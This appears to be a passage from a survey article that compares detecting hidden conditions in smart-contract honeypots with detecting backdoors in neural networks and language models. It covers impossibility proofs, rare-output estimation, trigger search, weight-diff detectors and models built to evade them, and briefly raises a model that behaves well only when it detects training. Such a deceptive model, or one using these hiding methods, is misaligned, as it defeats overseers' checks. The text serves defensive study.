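Zhou and colleagues documented a related contest that shows why some checks last longer than others. Some token projects give free tokens to each new participant, and attackers write contracts that create dozens of fake participants in one transaction. One defence rejects any participant whose address contains code, since people's accounts have none. But a contract's address also contains no code while its setup code is running, so attackers claimed the tokens then. This check stopped 14 attack transactions, while 887 got past it. A second defence requires the participant to be the account that started the transaction. It stopped three attacks, and Zhou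 and colleagues found none that got past it. To evade it, an attacker would have to send a separate transaction from each fake account, an expense the attack was designed to avoid.

A simulated sale resembles the second defence, because a scammer who evaded it by letting strangers sell would lose the money in the pool. Imposing the restriction later is cheaper. Blocking buyers one by one takes extra transactions, and Cernera and colleagues consider it more expensive and harder to do at scale, but a single switch for all trading, like Connective's, takes only one transaction.

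## What theory says about finding a hidden condition

Some limits on detection hold regardless of how inventive a contract's author is or how good the detection tool is. Researchers have proved several such limits for programs in general and for neural networks. The proofs concern three different tasks, and a result about one may not apply to another.

Detection means showing that a program contains a hidden condition. Elicitation means finding an input that satisfies the condition. Removal means making the program safe to use, which is sometimes possible without detection or elicitation. For example, the bot Scrooge McEtherface can cancel its whole transaction if an attack fails, so it can avoid losing its deposit to a honeypot it has not detected.

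### A visible lock without a key

Gift_1_ETH, a honeypot contract that Torres and colleagues describe, is easy to detect but practically impossible to unlock. Its logic is roughly:

```
set password(hash):      (costs at least 1 ether)
    if the password is not locked:
        store the hash

get gift(password):
    if the hash of the password equals the stored hash:
        send the whole balance to the caller

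lock password(hash):
    if the hash equals the stored hash:
        lock the password
```

A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. Computing a password's hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the password from its hash. Guessing is hopeless too, because there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible hashes.

The victim plans to replace the password rather than guess it. The password seems to be unlocked, so the victim pays 1 ether to store the hash of a new password and expects to collect the balance with it. But the contract's author has already locked the password in a call that Etherscan doesn't display, which makes this a hidden state update. The contract keeps the victim's ether and the old hash.

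Without the password, an analyst can find the comparison between the two hashes in the bytecode, see that a payout depends on it, and read from the contract's storage whether the password is locked. HoneyBadger's rule for hidden state updates also works without the password. Symbolic execution can derive the exact condition for the payout, that the hash of the input equals the stored number, but the solver would have to reverse the hash to produce a working input.

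### Conditions without a visible branch

In a neural network, detection can be as hard as elicitation. A simple network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and applies a function to the total. A common function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Each ReLU unit therefore acts as a branch that is either on or off, and nothing marks any of them as the hidden condition. The condition may also depend on a combination of many units that are all active on ordinary inputs.

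*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of this, which Thomas Read found. A logical formula takes 50 on-off switches as input and should output "yes" only when the last two are on. A tampered version also outputs "yes" when every switch is on except the last.

The tampered formula, if written in the obvious way, would have a part that turns on only when the first 49 switches are all on. A random setting does this about once in 560 trillion tries, so an analyst could find the tampering by looking for parts that almost never turn on. Read's version gives the same answers, including the wrong one on exactly one setting out of about 10<sup>15</sup>, but has no such part. On random settings, every "and" and "or" step in it receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time.

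Ordinary algebra is enough to find the extra condition in a formula this simple, but nobody has a comparable way to simplify a language model with billions of weights.

### Paths and activation patterns

HoneyBadger explored an average of 179 paths per contract. In a ReLU network, the closest equivalent of a path is an activation pattern, a list of which units are on and off. Within one pattern, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, which a solver can handle easily. But a network with 1,000 units has up to 2<sup>1000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301</sup>.

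Real networks can have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that before training, the average number of patterns is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Their experiments found that the bound was also a good guide during training. For a network with 1,000 units and two inputs, the bound is about a million patterns. With more than about 100 inputs, though, the bound for 1,000 units exceeds 2<sup>1000</sup>, and a language model represents each token with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their units have no clear on and off states to count.

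A cleverer method might avoid checking the patterns one by one, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

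The proof turns any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a network, with weights chosen so that the network gives a particular output on some input only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a step missing from the original proof, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to networks with just one layer.

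Networks built to encode puzzles are unusual, and ordinary ones may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Contracts also have very hard worst cases, such as the hash in Gift_1_ETH, but scanners work because most contracts are small and few of their branches depend on such problems.

### Rice's theorem and fixed-size models

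By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Misbehaves on at least one input" is such a property, so no method can correctly detect backdoors in every possible program, though one may still work for some programs.

The theorem applies to programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights, a maximum input length and limited numerical precision has finitely many possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each, so a tester could in principle try them all. The same is true of a single call to a contract, because Ethereum limits the computation in each transaction.

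Trying every input is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> different inputs of 1,000 tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether a faster method could exist for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When the arithmetic has fixed precision, a program can always determine whether any input leads to a given answer, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can be fast on every such transformer. Unlike the usual conclusion from NP-completeness, this doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds that the question is also decidable for state space models, another type of network, if either the input length or the precision is limited.

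These theorems describe how the work grows across families of larger and larger networks, so they don't determine how hard it is to check one particular model. Rice's theorem is also compatible with tools that succeed on many programs and fail on others. It may be more relevant to AI agents that can store data and run other programs without a fixed limit, since they resemble general-purpose computers more than a single model does.

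### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a tester gives a model *n* random prompts and it behaves well on all of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for simulated sales by random sellers. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After a million good answers, the limit is three in a million.

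That guarantee is useful against ordinary errors but hardly constrains a backdoor. If the trigger is a specific sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is one of 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible sequences. A tester would need to try about 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> random sequences for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take 12 years at a million per second. Putting many sequences into each prompt would reduce the number of prompts, but the model would still have to process more than 10<sup>14</sup> tokens.

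The 3/*n* limit also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it every time, so a failure rate of one in 10<sup>14</sup> during testing becomes nearly 100% for that attacker.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities too small for random testing. They estimated how often random text would make each of three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, choose a particular rare token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and tested methods limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

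One approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the bias. If the method makes an input 1,000 times more common, each occurrence gets one-thousandth of the usual weight. This gave the best estimates, but it relies on elicitation because it has to find some inputs that produce the output. With a trigger as hard to find as the password of Gift_1_ETH, it would estimate a probability of zero.

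Another approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the rare output. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the output. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each set of activations into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain random testing.

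Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and examined where the methods fail. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, probably because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent when they are not.

The paper's own method reaches the rare output in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, creates variations of them, and measures how many get closer. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer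 model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety test, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

The rare outputs in these experiments came from ordinary training, not from a planted trigger. The methods assume that ordinary activations hold some information about the rare ones. Someone who planted a backdoor could try to make the trigger's activations unlike any that occur on normal text, which would leave the methods little to extrapolate from.

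Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a test to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. Their method could extend a test of a million queries to a billion, but the three-token trigger would still be more than 100,000 times too rare for a test that size. The forecast also relies on risk rising steadily with the number of queries, which may not happen for a backdoor with a single exact trigger.

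### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester can choose prompts strategically instead of at random, and can examine the model's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this isn't enough to find some backdoors. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few minor details of any application so that the model approves it.

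If the bank has only black-box access, meaning it can submit applications and see the decisions but nothing else, the theorem covers every classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor such that no efficient tester without the key can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

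With white-box access, the bank can also read the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even then, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from one trained honestly. Their proof covers only two simple types of network. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, it assumes that a hidden group of mutually connected points is hard to find in a large random network of connections.

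The white-box result does not cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A tester can use that distribution to work out what clean weights should look like, and the theorem shows that backdoored weights look the same. The proof depends on having such a description, and nobody can give one in advance for the weights of a large trained model. Whether backdoors in these models can be hidden equally well is an open question.

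*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress the input. The later layers must not amplify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Under these conditions, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could do barely better than guessing which is which.

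Unlike the backdoors described so far, the one in their proof lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Such pairs exist in the honest models too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the key. The main difference between a backdoored model and an honest one is therefore what the trainer knows, and inspecting the weights could not reveal that.

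Some backdoors are more like Gift_1_ETH. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier language-model backdoor that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. However, the backdoor's presence isn't fully hidden.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues asked whether defence becomes easier if the defender only has to judge one input at a time. A company that runs a model could do this by checking each prompt as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

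1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger, and may also change it on a small share of other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The attacker cannot choose the trigger in this game, because an attacker who chose it along with the honest and backdoored models could make the two cases look identical to the defender.

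Defence is possible whenever the models belong to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender draws slightly fewer than 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and trains a new model on them. The sample has less than a one in five chance of containing any changed answers, so the new model will usually learn only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, then gives the input being checked to all the new models. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender rejects the input.

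The method works only if samples of that size are enough to learn the normal behaviour. The more complex the model, the more examples this takes, and the rarer the changed answers have to be. For a large language model, training the many replacements the defender needs would cost far more than most users could afford.

The method also cannot work for every kind of program. Christiano and colleagues proved that if certain cryptographic tools exist, an attacker can scramble a general program so that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. The main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

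A defender can protect some simple models without training anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end. If the inputs are random, each question halves the share that gets through, so giving a special answer to only one input in a million takes about 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches an endpoint that deep. A defender can therefore count the questions and treat an unusually long series as suspicious. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model reaches its answer.

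### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a hidden trigger without detecting it to washing hands. People can't see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

They explain the idea with a faulty program for addition. Suppose the program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user wants to know 27 + 48 but suspects the program may get it wrong. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 48 − 60, which is 88 modulo 100. The user then asks for 87 + 88 and gets 75, the correct answer to 27 + 48. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with different random numbers, the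 most common result is very likely to be correct. The user never learns whether the program's direct answer to 27 + 48 would have been wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models that predict a number. For example, a model might estimate the price of a flat from its size, where true prices rise in a straight line. To price a flat of 100 square metres, a user could ask about flats of 60 and 80 square metres instead. If the answers are $120,000 and $160,000, the line through those points gives $200,000 for 100 square metres. A false price planted at exactly 100 square metres would not affect this estimate. When the model has several inputs, the method picks pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, makes an estimate from each pair, and takes the median of many estimates.

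The number of questions doesn't increase with the number of inputs, and the user needs no new training data. But small errors in the model's answers grow when the line extends far beyond the two points. In the basic version of the method, these errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

This kind of removal doesn't require trusting the model. The user has to know that the model is accurate on average, which the user can confirm with a modest random sample, and that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for answers that are close to a straight line or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that the distribution of ordinary inputs has a known form. There is no known pattern of this kind linking the correct response to a written request with the responses to random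 other requests, so the method can't yet protect users of language models.

Simpler forms of removal have weaker guarantees. One, discussed in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to add random noise to each input, which might disrupt a trigger that depends on small details. This works only if the user knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it. The paper also proves that some backdoors can survive further training.

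### Poisoned data and ordinary training

The strongest impossibility results apply to attackers who can set the weights directly or control the randomness used in training. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data, which gives them much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

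An attacker installs a rule that covers many different triggers by training the model on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the attack succeeds, the model recognises triggers that were not in the training data, so the training process must have learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails.

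Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, every position had a secret weight, and whether a list was a trigger depended on the weighted sum of all 16 numbers modulo 1,024. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples.

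| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model on new lists | 86–94% correct | 50–51% correct |
| Defender's model on new lists | 85–93% correct | 48–51% correct |
| Attacker's model on its own training lists | 90–94% correct | 82–87% correct |

Guessing would give 50%. With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised most of its training examples but could not recognise new triggers, and the defender's model did no better.

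But the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, and for many backdoors it is the main problem. A model can easily learn a fixed three-token trigger from examples, but a tester without examples has 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible triggers to search. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An automated trigger search found good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings, but usually not for sets of ten.

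A hidden condition could also develop without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because an AI system might learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and behave differently when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled programs in their impossibility proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in the looser sense that people can't follow how it works.

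Their learning-based defence might not help here. If training produced the hidden condition once, training replacement models in a similar way could produce it again. The proof also requires a randomly chosen trigger, which nothing guarantees in this case. However, the model's developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of a model that detects whether the model is in training, but they acknowledge that few such defences exist so far.

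## Analysing a model without running it

A cautious buyer may want to examine a suspect model before running it, much as HoneyBadger analyses a contract's bytecode. How much this reveals depends on where the hidden condition is. A model consists of its weights and a computation graph, which lists the operations (such as multiplying, comparing and copying) and the order in which numbers pass through them. Most backdoors change only the weights, but an attacker can also write a condition into the graph, where it looks like the address check in AquaDrops.

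### Conditions in the computation graph

Researchers call this an architectural backdoor. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built one for services that process several users' prompts in one batch, where one user's prompt should not affect another's answer. The backdoor adds a few operations to the graph. Some add up numbers that the first layer computes from the start of a prompt, then compare the sum with a constant that represents the attacker's trigger. If the two match, other operations copy another user's answer to the attacker, or the attacker's answer to the other user.

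Because the condition and the copying are both explicit, ordinary program analysis can deal with them. Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker that numbers the users in the batch. For every value in the graph, it records the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose input could have influenced that value. Values from user 2's prompt start as (2, 2). Multiplying them by a weight leaves this pair unchanged, because weights belong to no user. Adding a value from user 3 gives (2, 3), which means two users' data have mixed. No later operation can undo this, since the lowest number can only fall and the highest can only rise. If user 2's answer still has the pair (2, 2), no other user's prompt can have affected it.

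The checker doesn't need to find the trigger, because it accounts for every possible data flow. It also doesn't need a solver to decide which paths are feasible, as symbolic execution of contracts does. Küchler and colleagues point out that complicated control flow in ordinary programs usually limits this kind of analysis to warnings about possible leaks. Model graphs have much simpler control flow, so the checker can prove that a model has no leaks.

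They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269, and it took less than 30 minutes on even the most complex model. The leaks were apparently accidental. They came from an operation that rounds numbers to save memory. The operation sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's unusually large value changes the rounding for everyone else. The other 1,050 files got neither result. The checker can analyse a model only if it has a rule for every operation in the graph and can work out the size of every table of numbers in advance.

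A proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so it could miss a backdoor that activates at a different size. It also assumes that the compiler, which turns the graph into machine instructions, doesn't add a backdoor. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that do this after the graph has passed inspection. Contract scanners that work from bytecode avoid this problem because they read the code that the blockchain executes.

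The checker's most important limit is that it detects only one kind of harm, the flow of data between users. It finds nothing wrong if a trigger in a user's prompt changes only that user's answer. It also does not examine the values of the weights, so a model with an ordinary backdoor could receive a perfect certificate. Like HoneyBadger's money filter, the method works because its designers could define the harm in advance as a flow from one place to another.

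### Proving that no trigger exists

When the condition is in the weights, a defender can try to prove that no trigger of a certain form exists. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, did this for small networks that recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They considered triggers that are patches of 3 by 3 pixels and make the network output a particular digit, whatever the rest of the image shows. The patch and its position must be the same on every image, and there are 676 possible positions.

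For each position, the method treats the nine pixels as unknowns that can have any brightness. It calculates, layer by layer, the range that each number in the network must lie in. It uses these ranges to derive a condition that the patch must satisfy to make the network misclassify a given image. If no patch can satisfy the conditions for all the images at once, that position is safe.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a simple example. Suppose two inputs, *x* and *y*, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these to get 2*x*, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that kept only the two ranges has to allow anything from −4 to 4. Such errors can grow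 with every layer. They can leave the verifier unable to prove that a safe network is safe, though they never make an unsafe one look safe.

Better verifiers keep track of how each number depends on the inputs. When the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into cases, such as one where a unit is on and one where it is off. In the worst case, they have to check exponentially many activation patterns.

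Pham and Sun tested 51 networks, most with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. Each network had ten digits as possible targets, which made 510 tasks, and they proved 455 of them safe for a set of 100 images. Verification took from 14 seconds to almost six hours for the small networks.

A proof about 100 images doesn't cover other images, so Pham and Sun added a statistical argument. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it will work on all five images in a random set at least 59% of the time, since 0.9<sup>5</sup> is about 0.59. At most 41% of such sets can be free of a working trigger. If a verifier proves clearly more than 41% of randomly drawn sets safe, a trigger that reliable is very unlikely to exist. In one example, 95 sets were enough to rule out a trigger for the digit 0. Pham and Sun tried this version on six networks. With the most favourable settings, they ruled out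 such triggers for all ten digits on three networks and for nine digits on a fourth. But the method was slow, and several other runs reached the ten-hour limit.

When a proof fails, the method searches for an actual trigger by running the network. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks on poisoned images that had a small white square in one corner. The backdoor worked properly in 33 of them, and the search found the exact white square in all 33.

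The search also found patches that made an unpoisoned network output 2 or 5 on at least 80% of images. The method can therefore show whether a trigger exists but not whether somebody planted it, just as the tests on tokens could not show what a creator intended.

### The reach of today's verifiers

Verifiers have improved since 2022, mostly at checking whether small changes to one particular input can change the network's answer. Checking for a patch trigger is harder because one patch has to work on many inputs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) presents a verifier for a related case, in which the attacker adds the same slight change to several images. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a patch trigger belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists generally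 believe to be harder than NP-complete ones.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a contest between 13 verifiers. The networks used in the contest show what the field considers a reasonable challenge.

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |
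| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a large network with two inputs can be easier than a small one with thousands. Some of the tasks for the 138-million-parameter classifier allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. Their designers gave them only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. SmolLM2-360M, one of the small language models in Khilar's experiments, has about 5,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

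More hardware helps only to a degree. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics processors, which halved the memory each needed. But in a six-layer network, this widened the calculated limits by more than 700, probably too much to prove anything useful. A second way of sharing the work left the limits unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39%. Such savings are small compared with the exponential growth in the number of cases.

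A proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round after each step. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for inputs so close to a boundary that rounding determines the answer. Contracts mostly avoid this problem because Ethereum calculates with whole numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guaranteed limits to small pretrained language models, such as BERT-tiny, but only for inputs near particular sentences, whereas a backdoor trigger can appear in any prompt. The verifier would also need an exact definition of a bad answer. Pham and Sun could use "the network outputs 2", but nobody has a comparable formula for insecure code or a dishonest reply.

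### Finding the trigger in a weight change

Statistics on weights give up the guarantee and look for traces that a backdoor leaves behind. Most of these methods compare a fine-tuned model with a trusted version. Khilar's method, which names a suspected trigger word without running the suspect model, has four steps:

1. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect's. The difference is what the suspect's training changed.
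2. For each token in the vocabulary, take the numbers that represent it when it enters one of the early layers. Multiply them by the weight change in that layer and measure the size of the result.
3. Make the same measurement on several clean fine-tuned models, and calculate how far the suspect's result lies above their average, in standard deviations.
4. Report the token with the highest score in any of the layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

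In one of Khilar's examples, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method picked "ledger" out of the whole vocabulary. The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model strengthens many of the same tokens. Raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. On three backdoored models, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it.

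Khilar wrote down the whole rule before the final test and didn't adjust it afterwards. The rule correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Eight were a fully fresh test, because Khilar invented their triggers after fixing every part of the rule. The triggers in the other six had already influenced the choice of which layers to read.

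Khilar then built models to evade the rule. The rule failed on all 16 models of one kind, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of them. It also failed on all eight models of a second kind, but the trigger still had the top score in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would produce. Other adaptations were less successful, and the rule still named a trigger token in 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 cases.

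Khilar also reviews detectors that only label a model as poisoned or clean. These detectors usually need many examples of both, such as 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters for each base model. An adapter is a small set of extra matrices that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. One detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 for one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The US research programme TrojAI likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar's own models had at most about half a billion parameters.

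### Finding the payload in a weight change

The method in Bulut (2026), *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for what the backdoor does rather than what triggers it. The main backdoor in the study makes a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address, for example to billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page summary of the words the change affects most. For one backdoored model, the summary shows that where the model is about to write "test", the change favours "invalid". This happened in none of 22 clean models. A language model then reads the summary and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and decides whether anything else relevant to security has changed.

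| What the fine-tuned model contained | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Same backdoor with a new false ending, ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| Change of one character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, installed through an adapter | 0 of 48 |
| No backdoor | 7 of 320 |

The language model also described the change correctly in all 40 detections of the main backdoor. But if one fine-tuned model in 100 had this backdoor, only about 28% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

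The results may also depend more on the page than on the language model that reads it. A simple script that applied fixed rules to the same page did almost as well, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the language model flagged none of the 47.

As with TrapHunter, a departure from the trusted version can be legitimate, so the description of the intended change matters. When Bulut's description listed the redirect as intentional, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47. A real buyer could use the supplier's contract or release notes in the same way, if they are accurate and complete.

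Backdoors are also much easier to detect with a clean model for comparison. In earlier experiments by Bulut, a language model could examine the weights with its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean model, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17.

The failure on adapters is harder to interpret, because other detectors have separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. Those detectors learned from labelled examples, while Bulut's page has a fixed format that may not show the relevant change. A quick check that ran the models on six ordinary tasks caught 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and 46 of the 47 models with the main backdoor. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

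Both studies compare a fine-tuned model with its base, which can also produce false alarms. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a model also learns to recognise a phrase from harmless training examples that contain it. A detector might therefore find a phrase that was merely common in training. Khilar guarded against this with decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers. Bulut trained clean models on answers that contained "invalid" as often as a backdoored model's did, and the language model flagged 5 of 640. This result offers limited reassurance because the word rarely appeared on those models' pages, so the language model seldom had to tell the two cases apart.

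*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead extracts the main directions of the weight change, then monitors the model in use for prompts that activate them unusually strongly. The method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts with under 1% false alarms. But it catches an attack as it happens rather than inspecting the model beforehand.

### Turning weights back into programs

A defender would not need to guess what traces a backdoor leaves if they could translate a model's weights into a program that people can read. Researchers have done this for some very small or unusual networks.

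The clearest case is a network that plays the video game Breakout. The AI model Astra wrote the network's weights directly instead of training them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI agents translated the network into Python code. The agents could analyse the weights but could not run the network or simulate the game. One agent's code matched the network in every game state.

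The translation was possible because Astra had in effect written a program. Astra had set only 4% of the network's weights, and had given the decision units weights of 200 to 1,000, which made them switch fully on or off. A network trained to play the same game used nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08, and had no such on-off units for the agents to read.

Training can make a model easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task by themselves.

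One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. In an early layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

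Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did produce the wrong ending for long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading the circuit therefore revealed inputs that cause a failure, which is what a search for backdoors needs, though this failure was an accident of training.

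However, the researchers already knew which task they were looking for. They used examples of each task to find its circuit, then spent about a day working out each of the three circuits by hand. Someone searching for a hidden trigger has no such examples. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse circuits will eventually be readable without task examples. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections, including those that belong to other tasks, so tracing them all seems feasible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds some support, since many single weights in sparse models can be explained separately, unlike those in ordinary models.

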